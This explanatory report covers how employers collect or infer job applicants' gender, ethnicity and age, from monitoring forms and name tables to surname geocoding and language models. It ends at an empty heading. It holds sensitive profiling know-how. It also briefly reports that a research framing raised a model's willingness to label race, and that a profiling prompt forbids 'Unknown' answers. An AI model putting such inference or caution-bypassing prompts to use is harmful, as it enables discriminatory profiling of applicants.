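# Inferring gender, ethnicity and age from job applications, and the risks of storing them

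## Job applications, protected characteristics and discrimination

An employer discriminates in hiring when it unfairly disadvantages applicants because they belong to a particular group, such as women, an ethnic minority or older people. Most countries have laws against this. A *protected characteristic* is a personal attribute for which such laws restrict unequal treatment, and the lists differ from place to place. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and a separate statute protects workers aged 40 and over. Britain's Equality Act 2010 names nine characteristics, including age, sex and race.

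An employer can learn an applicant's protected characteristics in two ways. A *supplied characteristic* is one that the applicant states, whether or not the employer asked for it. An *inferred characteristic* is one that a person or software guesses from other information, such as a first name. Where either kind can enter the process, and what it can affect, depends on the route the application takes.

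### From form to shortlist

Suppose a graduate applies for a trainee post at a large company. Her application materials are a CV (résumé), a motivation letter (cover letter), a form and a questionnaire, which she may answer through a chatbot. Applicant tracking software receives them, and one component, the parser, copies her contact details, skills, work history and education from the CV into separate database fields so that recruiters can search and sort candidates. The company usually keeps this record after the vacancy closes, because it may want to approach her about another one. The record includes her first name and year of graduation as well as her qualifications.

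A *screening system* is software that scores, ranks or filters applicants before or alongside a human recruiter. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence on such systems from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. The employers took part voluntarily, so the evidence may make the average company's practices look better than they are.

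Screening often starts with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds the required qualification. A "no" ends the application. The remaining applicants are then scored on their CVs and written answers, their play in behavioural games, or their interview transcripts. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places and tests every eligible applicant for personality traits it considers desirable. Scoring is attractive because reading that many applications at five minutes each would take one person about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work.

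Recruitment software usually gives each applicant a "fit" score. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the recruiter sets weights for features that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and the software profiles each applicant against them. In the simplest version, with weights of 0.6 for adaptability and 0.4 for resourcefulness, an applicant who gets 70 for the first and 50 for the second scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62.

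What happens to the 62 depends on the employer. In a use case from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the software emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark and ranks everybody else. Hiring managers invite the top of the list to interview and reject the others by hand, without considering every application. A person first assesses candidates individually at the interview. The ICO classes both kinds of rejection before the interview as solely automated decisions, even though managers send the second kind themselves. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that applicants in the UK can contest such decisions and ask for a human to review them.

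The ICO disagreed with most of the employers, who believed that their tools only supported human decisions. In one of its case studies, a manager's dashboard marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. One person's application may therefore be read carefully while another's, for the same job, is rejected on its score with little human review.

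Kill questions fall outside the ICO's definition of a decision because the software only applies a fixed rule. This distinction doesn't matter when measuring who gets through, because requiring a certificate can exclude more of one group than another, just as a score can.

It is harder to establish how many employers screen this way, and much of the published data comes from companies that sell the software. SHRM, a professional association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Some 27% of respondents reported AI in recruiting and 39% reported it somewhere in HR. The HR-wide figure was 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees. SHRM did not weight the answers, so they may not represent employers in general. The 27% also covers more than screening, since a forum recap from SHRM (2026) lists writing job adverts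 among the common uses, alongside résumé screening and candidate matching. But a kill question needs no AI, so simple automatic filtering may well be more widespread than the survey suggests. In Singapore, nearly half of the employers that use AI in HR use it for recruitment, according to an employers' federation survey reported in *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so* (Salim, 2026). The equivalent share in SHRM's sample is about 69% (27 out of 39).

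### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination* means treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic. The closest US term is *disparate treatment*. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The closest US term is *disparate impact*. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, disparate treatment under Title VII is intentional, whereas a disparate impact can be unlawful without proof that the employer intended it.

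An employer that throws away applications from women discriminates directly. A requirement of ten years' unbroken employment applies to everyone, but it excludes more women than men because women more often interrupt their careers to care for children. Whether the requirement is unlawful depends on its justification. US courts decide this in three steps, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen. The applicant first shows that a particular practice has a disparate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is relevant to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm to the group. In Britain and the EU, the employer has to show, roughly, that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

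The unbroken career in this example is a *proxy*, meaning information that correlates with a protected characteristic without being one itself. First names correlate with sex and ethnicity, and a graduation year gives a fair idea of age. A screening system with no field for sex or age may still work from data that contains many such proxies.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Group differences in hiring show up first in the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. Consider an invented pool of 1,000 applicants in two groups:

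| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| B | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Both | 1,000 | 470 | 47% |

The *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb that flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70, so the rule flags group B. If 80 applicants from group B had been selected instead of 70, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the rule would not have flagged the group.

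The rule doesn't account for the size of the pool. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap as wide as this one would arise by luck in well under one in a thousand pools of 1,000. In a pool a tenth of that size, with 40 of 80 selected from group A and 7 of 20 from group B, the ratio is still 0.70, but luck would produce such a gap almost one time in four. The rule can also miss a problem that builds up over several stages, because selection rates multiply from one stage to the next, and so do their ratios. If a test and an interview each have a ratio of 0.85, both pass, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 and fails.

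A flag does not establish discrimination. In US law, it is evidence of a disparate effect, the first of the three steps, and the employer can still justify the practice. A *bias audit* compares a screening system's results across protected groups, using this rule or a statistical test.

The rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by federal agencies including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* gave the main objection, which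 is that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent pressures them to discriminate by race to even out those outcomes. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Employers would still have reason to do the calculation because disparate-impact liability is written into Title VII itself and would remain without the guidelines, as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) emphasized to employers.

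### How good is a guess?

Filling in the table above requires knowing each applicant's group. When applicants have not stated it, a system may have to guess, and researchers use a few standard measures of how well it guesses. Suppose the system tries to identify the members of group B.

- *Accuracy* is the share of all applicants whose group the system guesses correctly.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of actual group B members whom the system labels as B.
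- *Specificity* is the share of people outside group B whom the system correctly labels as not B.
- *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen member of group B a higher "B" score than a randomly chosen non-member, with 0.5 as the chance level and 1 as perfect separation.

Accuracy alone can be very misleading when one group is much larger than the other. If 800 of 1,000 applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B, a system that labels everyone A is 80% accurate. Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is zero because it identifies no one in group B, and its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

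### Why an employer's knowledge matters

The clearest evidence that such inferences affect hiring comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications with matching qualifications but different names and count the replies. *Ethnic discrimination in hiring decisions* (Eva Zschirnt and Didier Ruedin, 2016) pooled more than 700 such tests from 1990 to 2015. Ethnic-minority applicants had 49% lower odds of an interview invitation than equally qualified majority applicants. Odds are not rates, so if 30% of majority applicants received an invitation, about 18% of minority applicants would. A name can suggest social class or a foreign upbringing as well as ethnicity, and the experiments do not isolate which of these recruiters react to, but little else differs between the applications. These experiments tested human recruiters; researchers have since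 run similar tests on language models.

Employers can try to prevent discrimination by hiding the characteristic from whoever makes the decision. But an employer that never learns its applicants' groups has only the bottom row of the table, 470 selected out of 1,000, and cannot calculate the selection rates of 50% and 35% or their ratio of 0.70. Many of the employers that spoke to the ICO had not fully assessed whether their outcomes were biased, and only a few reviewed them regularly. Asking applicants for the missing information is also difficult, partly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data revealing ethnic origin.

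Since 1966 the EEOC has required private US employers with at least 100 staff to report each year how many men, women and members of each racial and ethnic group they employ in each job category. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the requirement (EEOC, 2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told the hearing that the reporting "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In its proposal, the EEOC also called the data unnecessary for enforcing the law (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that without the reports the agency would lose a critical means of uncovering patterns of discrimination.

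Those reports count people who already have jobs. The stakes are more immediate with applicants, because the employer has not yet decided whom to hire. Without knowing applicants' gender, ethnicity and age, an employer cannot easily check its hiring for discrimination, but that knowledge also allows it to discriminate.

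## Characteristics that applicants supply themselves

The simplest way for an employer to learn an applicant's gender, ethnicity or age is for the applicant to state it. Applicants may do so on a monitoring form that the employer withholds from recruiters, in answer to a question in the application itself, or unprompted in a CV or letter. The same fact can appear in all three places, but applicants expect the employer to treat it differently in each.

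### What applicants expect

A graduate applying for a trainee post ticks "female", "Pakistani" and an age band on the monitoring form. The employer has promised that the hiring team won't see her answers, so she expects it to use them only in totals for all applicants. A recruiter who filtered candidates by those answers would break the promise, even if the filter was meant to help her.

The application form has boxes for the applicant's title, date of birth and nationality, although many countries limit what employers may ask. She knows that a recruiter can read her answers and assumes they serve an administrative purpose, such as addressing her correctly or checking her right to work. But the title "Ms" also reveals her sex, and she would probably be surprised to find that a screening system had used it to score her.

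Applicants sometimes reveal personal characteristics without being asked. An applicant may mention in her motivation letter that she chaired a women's engineering society, because she wants credit for the leadership it shows. Others add a photo or their pronouns, or mention parental leave to explain a gap in their employment. An employer can't easily hide these disclosures from recruiters, because they often come with a qualification or an explanation that recruiters need. They can also involve inference, since a reader still has to conclude from the society that the applicant is a woman.

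Some companies store personal characteristics from CVs but hide them from recruiters. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers (2026) explain in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that its recruiters see candidates' education, experience and skills in search results, but the company masks names, photos, dates of birth and gender. Only about 41% of the CVs in the study's data had a self-reported gender, and Jobindex has stopped asking for it.

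### How a monitoring form works

A monitoring form, which British employers often call an equal opportunities form, collects data on protected characteristics for statistics, and answering is usually voluntary. On Applied, a British recruitment platform, applicants complete it right after registering. *Encouraging sexual orientation disclosure in recruitment* (Nicks, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) describes the version in use in late 2019, which opened with an apology for "some questions that are none of our business". It covered gender, age, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation, parents' education and eligibility for free school meals as a child. Each question had a list of categories and a "prefer not to say" option. At the bottom, applicants chose whether to let Applied record the form, and opting out withheld every answer. Applicants could return to the form and change it while completing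 the rest of the application.

Applicants on USAJOBS, the US federal government's job site, fill in a voluntary demographic section once, in their profile, and then decide with each application whether to attach it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the site, promised on one of its applicant forms that the officials making the selection would receive no data about individuals. Only OPM's HR staff, who had no part in considering applicants for a particular job, would see the form, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would get totals. OPM's stated reasons for asking included the 1978 guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule. The EEOC now plans to rescind parts of those guidelines.

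The US government has since cut back on collecting and sharing such data. In May 2025 the administration's Merit Hiring Plan told agencies not to use statistics on race, sex or ethnicity in hiring decisions. OPM continued to collect applicants' answers on USAJOBS but stopped giving them to agencies that had no justified use for them. A form for federal contractors, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Voluntary Self‐Identification of Disability Form*, went out of use on 21 September 2026.

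### How many applicants answer

Most applicants on Applied did answer. Nicks and colleagues analysed 24,581 first-time users, and in the group that saw the platform's usual form, 13.4% opted out of the whole thing. The others rarely refused a particular question:

| Characteristic | Disclosed | Kept the form but withheld this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 85.6% | 1.0% |
| Age | 84.8% | 1.8% |
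| Ethnicity | 84.3% | 2.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 80.4% | 6.2% |

Nearly all the missing gender data therefore came from the single choice at the bottom of the form, and very few people objected to the gender question itself.

These rates are probably higher than most employers could expect. Applied promotes anonymous hiring, and its users are young. Of those who gave both their age and sexual orientation, more than four in five were under 40. The figures also describe people who started an application, fewer than half of whom had submitted one by the end of the study.

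Applicants shared their demographic data much less often on USAJOBS. *Increasing Voluntary Submission of Demographics Information with USAJOBS Applications*, a study by the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, covers 2.6 million applications from nearly 800,000 people between October 2016 and January 2017. The office randomly assigned users to different versions of the site. When applicants had to choose to attach their demographic data, 59.7% of applications included it. Attaching the data by default, with a chance to opt out, raised the share by 9.4 percentage points, and combining that default with a simpler explanation raised it by 11.2 points. Some of the increase may have come from people who didn't notice the setting, which would make their answers less clearly voluntary.

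People's stated willingness to share this data doesn't quite match either figure. theHRDIRECTOR's *Nearly half of employers request diversity data from job applicants* reports an undated poll in which 80% of professionals were happy to share diversity data when applying, but only 67% would disclose their gender and 62% their ethnicity or nationality. Willingness was higher among 18–24-year-olds (92%) than among people in their thirties (77%), which may partly explain the high rates on Applied.

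Nicks and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found three main reasons why applicants refuse to supply this information. Some don't trust the employer to store the data securely, some fear that an answer will hurt their chances, and some don't see what the data is for. Members of majority groups can also fear for their chances, because they may expect diversity policies to count against them.

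The researchers then tested a different introductory message for each reason, including a promise that the hiring team would not see the answers. None had a significant effect on disclosure of any characteristic or on the opt-out rate. Applicants may not read introductions to forms, or a promise about privacy may remind them to worry about it. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the trial, owned a small stake in Applied, though it is hard to see how the null result would have benefited the platform.

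Changing the procedure can have a much larger effect. Nicks and colleagues cite the Home Office, a British government department, which required staff to complete a monitoring form before they could view their payslips. The response rate on sexual orientation rose from 29% to 98%. But the 98% includes everyone who selected "prefer not to say", so the share of usable answers may have risen far less.

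### Where self-report falls short

Researchers usually test how well a system guesses gender or ethnicity by comparing its guesses with people's own answers. No outside record settles a person's ethnicity, and the applicant can describe it better than someone who has only seen a name. In the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the regulator's auditors criticised providers that estimated candidates' characteristics instead of asking them, because the estimates were too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Age is easier to verify, since an employer can check a date of birth against a passport.

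For some purposes, though, the applicant's own answer is the wrong one. A recruiter who discriminates acts on what he believes about an applicant. If he rejects a woman because he thinks she is Pakistani, but she described herself as Indian on the monitoring form, her rejection will count towards the wrong group's selection rate.

The categories applicants choose from may also fit them badly. In OPM's *FY25 Federal Equal Opportunity Recruitment Program (FEORP) Annual Report* (2026), "White" includes people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa. An employer using that definition could reject every applicant with an Arabic name, and a comparison of racial groups would show at most a slightly lower selection rate for White applicants.

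Official figures on missing answers do not always show how many people refused to answer. According to OPM, 11.4% of federal executive-branch employees did not indicate a race in the 2025 fiscal year, and 11.3% were Hispanic or Latino, which OPM counts as an ethnicity separate from race. A year earlier the two figures were 11.0% and 10.9%. This suggests that most of the "missing" people are Hispanic employees whom the race categories leave out, and that the true refusal rate is much lower. The federal hiring system's manual, USA Staffing's *AFDW Application Metrics for Demographics Job Aid*, combines applicants who left the disability question blank with those who chose not to answer it, so refusals cannot be counted separately.

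Applicants' answers can also change. Someone with a Black mother and a White father may tick "two or more races" on one form and "Black" on the next, and an applicant who changes gender will want to correct an old record. An age band goes out of date as the applicant gets older. If an employer keeps applications for future vacancies, an answer that was right when the applicant gave it may be wrong by the time the employer uses it.

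### Résumé whitening

Applicants who expect discrimination have a reason to withhold their personal characteristics, and they can do so in the CV as well as on the form. *Résumé whitening* means removing or toning down signs of ethnicity in a job application. In *Whitened résumés* (2016), Sonia Kang, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues studied the practice among Black and Asian job seekers in North America, using interviews, a laboratory experiment and fictitious applications to real employers.

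In one study, 36% of the 59 students interviewed said they had whitened a résumé. Some had replaced a first name, such as "Lei" with "Luke". Others had left out ethnic student organisations or added hobbies that they thought White employers would find familiar. Some students rejected the practice. In the study's laboratory experiment, participants wrote résumés for particular job adverts and were about half as likely to whiten them when the employer presented itself as valuing diversity.

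Applicants' trust in adverts that mention diversity appears to have been misplaced. The researchers sent 1,600 invented résumés to employers in 16 US metropolitan areas, varying the first name and the listed experience. About 25% of the Black applicants' résumés drew a response when both the name and the experience were whitened, compared with 10% when neither was. For Asian applicants the figures were 21% and 11.5%. Employers whose adverts mentioned diversity treated the unwhitened résumés no better than other employers did. Applicants who left their résumés unwhitened because they trusted such an advert were therefore less likely to get a response than those who whitened them anyway.

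The experiment doesn't completely isolate employers' reactions to ethnicity, because whitening the experience section also changes what the applicant seems to have done. Still, the response rates show that applicants can have good reason to hide their ethnicity. So the more an applicant expects her ethnicity to matter, the less her CV reveals about it. She may well still answer a monitoring form truthfully if she believes that recruiters won't see it.

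### Selective non-response

A low response rate doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between groups. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the employer selected 70 of group B's 200 members and rejected 130. If 60% of the selected and 60% of the rejected answer a survey, the respondents are 42 selected and 78 rejected applicants. Their selection rate is 42 ÷ 120 = 35%, the same as for all 200 members.

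The trouble starts when the outcome affects who answers. Suppose the employer sends the survey after its decision, and 80% of the selected but only 40% of the rejected reply:

| Group B | Applicants | Response rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 70 | 80% | 56 |
| Rejected | 130 | 40% | 52 |
| All | 200 | 54% | 108 |

Now 56 of group B's 108 respondents were successful, or 52%. If group A's answers are representative, its rate is still 50%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's then rises from 0.70 to 1.04, so group B no longer falls below the four-fifths threshold.

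The size of the error depends only on the ratio of the two response rates. The true odds of selection in group B are 70 to 130. Selected applicants are twice as likely to reply, which doubles the odds among respondents to 140 to 130, or 52%. Response rates of 40% and 20% would give the same wrong figure from half as many replies. The error can also go in the other direction if rejected applicants suspect discrimination and are keener to reply. If 80% of them reply and only 40% of selected applicants do, group B's apparent selection rate falls to 28 ÷ 132 = 21%.

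The employer knows who was selected, so it can check whether response rates differ by outcome even without knowing anyone's group. If 60% of group A replied whatever the outcome, the employer would see replies from 63% of all selected applicants and 55% of all rejected ones. That difference looks small because group A is four times as large as group B and dilutes group B's larger difference, but it is enough to conceal the whole gap.

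Asking applicants about their characteristics before the hiring decision prevents disappointment at being rejected from influencing who replies. The sample may still be unrepresentative. For example, applicants with weaker qualifications may be less willing to answer, and they are also more likely to be rejected. Another difficulty is applicants' fear that their answers will affect the decision. Surveying them afterwards largely removes this fear, except among those who think the employer will keep their answers for the next vacancy.

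If the employer asked only the successful applicants, it would learn that 70 of the 470 belonged to group B, but it couldn't calculate the group's selection rate without knowing how many of its members had applied.

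## How characteristics are inferred from names, CVs, letters and questionnaires

An employer can estimate gender, ethnicity or age from a job application even when applicants don't state them. The simplest method is to look up the first name in a table, and the most elaborate is to give the whole application to a language model. Every method relies on data about other people, so it is less accurate for applicants who differ from them.

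### Name tables

A name table records how many women and men have each first name. A new person is then labelled with the gender more common for their name. Kaya and Bogers built one for Jobindex, the Danish job portal, from about 600,000 pairs of names and self-reported genders. To test it, they repeatedly set aside a tenth of the pairs and predicted those genders from the rest. The table gave a label for 94.5% of people, with an F1 score of 99.25 out of 100. An F1 score is high only if most people labelled as women are women and most women get that label.

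The table covered far fewer of the people who hadn't stated their gender, leaving nearly two in five of them without a label. It gives no label when a name isn't listed or the user left the name field blank.

Unisex names cause errors even when the table is large. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies in a table are women, a tool that assigns each name its most common gender labels every Leslie a woman and gets 23% of them wrong. Such errors don't cancel out in a larger group. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) uses the example of Miaoran, which a tool might rate as 60% female. About 60 of 100 applicants with that name would be women, but the tool would label all 100 as women. Adding up the probabilities instead of the labels gives roughly the right total, but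 doesn't show which applicants are men.

The table may also come from the wrong country. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Rare names are unreliable indicators of gender even if the table includes them, because a name with only three recorded bearers, all women, appears 100% female.

Transliteration can remove the information about gender from a name. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟 and 张薇, a masculine and a feminine Chinese name that both become "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters. A larger table of names would not help distinguish them. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured the problem with 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Their source recorded the gender of about 30 million company shareholders, so they knew how many men and women had each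 name. Even a perfect table would have been right about only 80% of people on average. Genderize.io, a popular commercial tool, labelled 79% of the names and was right about 65% of the people who had them.

### Surname and place

Estimates of ethnicity usually start from the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG) combines those figures with where a person lives. An employer often has both, because many applicants put their address on their CV. For each group, BISG multiplies two numbers:

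P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 100%.

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Her district is home to 0.1% of all members of group A and 0.4% of all members of group B. Multiplying these figures gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for group A and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for group B. The probability that she belongs to B is therefore 0.0016 ÷ (0.0006 + 0.0016), or 73%, compared with 40% based on her surname alone.

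The calculation assumes that surname and place are independent within each group, so that members of group B with this surname are as likely to live in the district as any other members of group B. But many of them may come from mixed families and live where group A lives, in which case the share of them living in the district might be 0.1% instead of 0.4%. That would equal the share for group A, and her probability of belonging to B would stay at 40%.

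Pipal and colleagues tested these methods on nearly 18,000 North Carolina voters who had described themselves as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. North Carolina is one of the few US states that record voters' self-reported race. Using surnames alone, the software was right for 63.5% of the voters it could label. Adding the voter's county raised this to 70.7%, and using the census tract, an area the size of a neighbourhood, raised it to 74.1%. A neural network called pyethnicity reached 78.5% without any address. It was trained on voter files to process first names and surnames as sequences of letters, so it can guess race even from names that were not in its training data.

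### Ages from dates

A degree from 2001 suggests an age of about 47 in 2026, assuming graduation at about 22. But someone who graduated at 35 would now be about 60. Few people graduate much younger than 22, so a graduation year is better evidence of a minimum age than of an exact one. The annotators in *Guidelines and Annotation Framework for Arabic Author Profiling* (2018) used LinkedIn profiles this way, reasoning that anyone who finished university in 2000 had to be over 35.

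Late graduation is common enough to distort ages estimated from graduation dates. People over 26 earned 18% of US bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2013, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Science & Engineering Degree Attainment*. Assuming graduation at 22 would underestimate all their ages by more than four years. Brookings found that the share of late graduates has grown most among Hispanic and Black graduates, so the method may increasingly underestimate their ages in particular.

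Other dates can narrow the range of likely ages. The year someone left school usually indicates age better than the year of their degree, because people leave school at more similar ages. SHRM lists requests for birth dates, school graduation dates and college transcripts among the ways employers try to find out an applicant's age.

A CV without dates may still give some indication of age. *Multidimensional Skills on LinkedIn Profiles* (Woessmann, 2025) found that, on average across nearly 9 million US graduates, people with more experience list more skills. This would be a weak basis for guessing one applicant's age, since a young programmer can easily list more skills than an older teacher.

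### Text classifiers

A text classifier learns which words distinguish two groups of writers, using documents whose writers have stated their group. Many classifiers begin with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to words that few documents contain. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, multiply the number of times a word appears in a document by:

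log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word) + 1

If 900 of 1,000 CVs contain "managed", each use of the word has a weight of log(1,000 ÷ 900) + 1 = 1.1. If only ten contain "ballet", each use of that word has a weight of 5.6.

Logistic regression then learns a coefficient for every word. Suppose positive coefficients point to women and negative ones to men, and the model has learned 0.3 for "ballet" and −0.1 for "managed". A CV that contains each word once scores 0.3 × 5.6 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.57. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) turns this into a probability of 83% that the applicant is a woman. A real classifier adds up the contributions of hundreds of words, most with small coefficients. Anyone can read the coefficients and see which words drove a prediction.

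This approach treats every word as unrelated to the others, so what a classifier learns about "ballet" doesn't apply to "gymnastics". *Embeddings* address this by representing each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. What the classifier learns about one word then partly applies to similar words. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, also adjust each word's numbers to the sentence around it.

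More complex methods don't always infer gender more accurately. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) compared three methods on the same résumés after removing names, gendered words and hobbies. TF-IDF reached an AUC of 0.75 and a transformer reached 0.82, but averaging the embeddings of all the words reached only 0.68, probably because averaging dilutes the few revealing words with hundreds of ordinary ones.

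### Language models

The newest method is to ask a language model. Pipal and colleagues gave two small models from 2025 the full names and country of the North Carolina voters and asked for a racial category. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 91% of the voters, and 79% of those labels were correct. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of them, but 89% of its labels were correct. It refused to label 21% of voters and returned "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabelled.

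Small changes to the request greatly affected how often Haiku labelled voters. In a trial with 200 voters, a message explaining that the results were for research raised the share it labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on the voters it labelled fell from 80% to 61%. When the researchers asked for "ethnic or cultural background" instead, it labelled 1%. In a larger trial, adding the voter's county made it answer less often, although the county should have made the task easier. The researchers suspect that the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person, which safety training may teach models to avoid.

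Some of Haiku's refusals were justified, as with Chinese names written in Latin letters. It labelled only 8% of a set of 200 by gender, and got 94% of those right. When the researchers instead asked which gender each name was more common for, it answered every time and was right for 55%, little better than chance. Stronger models have appeared since, but transliteration removes information about gender that no model can recover from the name alone.

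The person writing the prompt can also tell the model not to use such caution. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers personal attributes from information collected about someone online. Its prompt for education level tells the model to act as an expert investigator and never to answer "Unknown". Where direct evidence is missing, the model has to guess from hints such as occupation, income and age, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. An employer who used a similar prompt on applications would get an answer for every applicant, including those whose documents contain almost no evidence.

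Language models can also respond to an applicant's apparent gender without being asked about it. Leininger and colleagues took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and paired each with 40 names. Half of the names were male and half were Turkish. The researchers had several models write a résumé for every pairing. Each profile's qualifications stayed the same whatever the name, but the wording of the résumés changed. For women's names, the models more often used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist. For men's names, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered equivalent, *Fachmann/-frau*, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more often used *Profi*. These differences were consistent enough for a simple classifier to infer the gender of the name after the researchers had removed the name.

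Turkish and German names left almost no such trace. The gender in these résumés is also only the gender the model associated with the name, so a man whose name it associates with women would probably get a résumé with the wording it uses for women.

### What CVs reveal

An employer can use all of these methods at once on a CV, because it usually contains a name, an address, dates and a lot of text. The largest studies of real CVs have been about gender.

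Parasurama and Sedoc had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms, along with the applicants' self-reported gender. With the names left in, logistic regression on TF-IDF features predicted gender with an AUC of 0.88. Part of this could reflect occupation, since men and women tend to have different jobs, so they paired each man's résumé with a woman's that had the same degree and field, similar skills and about the same experience. The AUC fell only to 0.85. In their transformer, words such as "ballet", "receptionist" and "skincare" were associated with women, and "scout", "forklift" and "fantasy" with men.

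Work histories can reveal gender even without a name. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 6.9 million Chinese résumés from 2014 and 2015 in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*. They trained an early GPT-type model only on applicants' summaries of their work experience. It predicted gender with 80% accuracy in a balanced sample, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers also matched women and men on occupation, degree and age, accuracy fell to 72%. These differences therefore explain about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing, and most of the rest presumably comes from how people describe their work. The women wrote shorter résumés with longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary.

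The model was less accurate for applicants with higher degrees, perhaps because education teaches people to write in a more standard style. *The Resume Paradox* (2023), an analysis of millions of US résumés, found that the language gap between men and women varies by occupation, so a classifier that works well for an employer's warehouse staff may do worse for its lawyers.

These models are old, and newer ones may well infer more from the same text. Both studies also used résumés written before AI writing tools became common. If applicants use a language model to rewrite their CVs, some of their own style will disappear, and wording the model associates with their names may replace it.

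### Motivation letters

A motivation letter contains fewer dates than a CV but more prose, and in some languages the grammar can reveal an applicant's gender even if they mention nothing personal. For example, a German applicant who calls herself a *Beraterin* (the feminine form of "consultant") reveals that she is a woman.

There is little evidence about how well software can use such letters. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Parasurama and Sedoc tested them. The closest evidence is Qu and colleagues' finding that gender was easier to predict from microblog posts than from résumés, and hardest to predict from the abstracts of scientific papers. Gender was therefore easier to predict when the format was less standard. Letters have a looser format than CVs, so they may make gender easier to predict, but many applicants copy a template, which would make it harder.

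Human readers seem to react to gendered language in cover letters. Qu and colleagues cite research in which women who used less feminine language in their letters were less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields. This doesn't show that anyone could have identified the women from the text alone.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires range from a few yes/no questions to long lists of skills and preferences. The German job-matching questionnaire that Leininger and colleagues used has 23 questions with 1,058 options in total. About half of the options concern preferences, and applicants who complete the questionnaire select about 100 options on average. It has no questions about name, age, gender or ethnicity.

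Answers can still act as proxies, and many weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose that half of the applicants are women and that a particular answer is 1.2 times as common among women as among men. An applicant who gives that answer has only a 55% probability of being a woman. Ten such answers would raise the odds to 6.2 to 1, or 86%, if the answers were independent, as BISG assumes surname and place are. In practice they overlap. Someone who wants part-time work may also want a short commute, and the second answer then adds less information than the first.

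How far this happens with real questionnaires is unclear. Leininger and colleagues couldn't check it, because the profiles they received didn't include applicants' actual gender or ethnicity. The same classifiers can analyse letters and free-text answers, including those typed to a chatbot, although a short answer contains less text to analyse.

### Accuracy by characteristic and group

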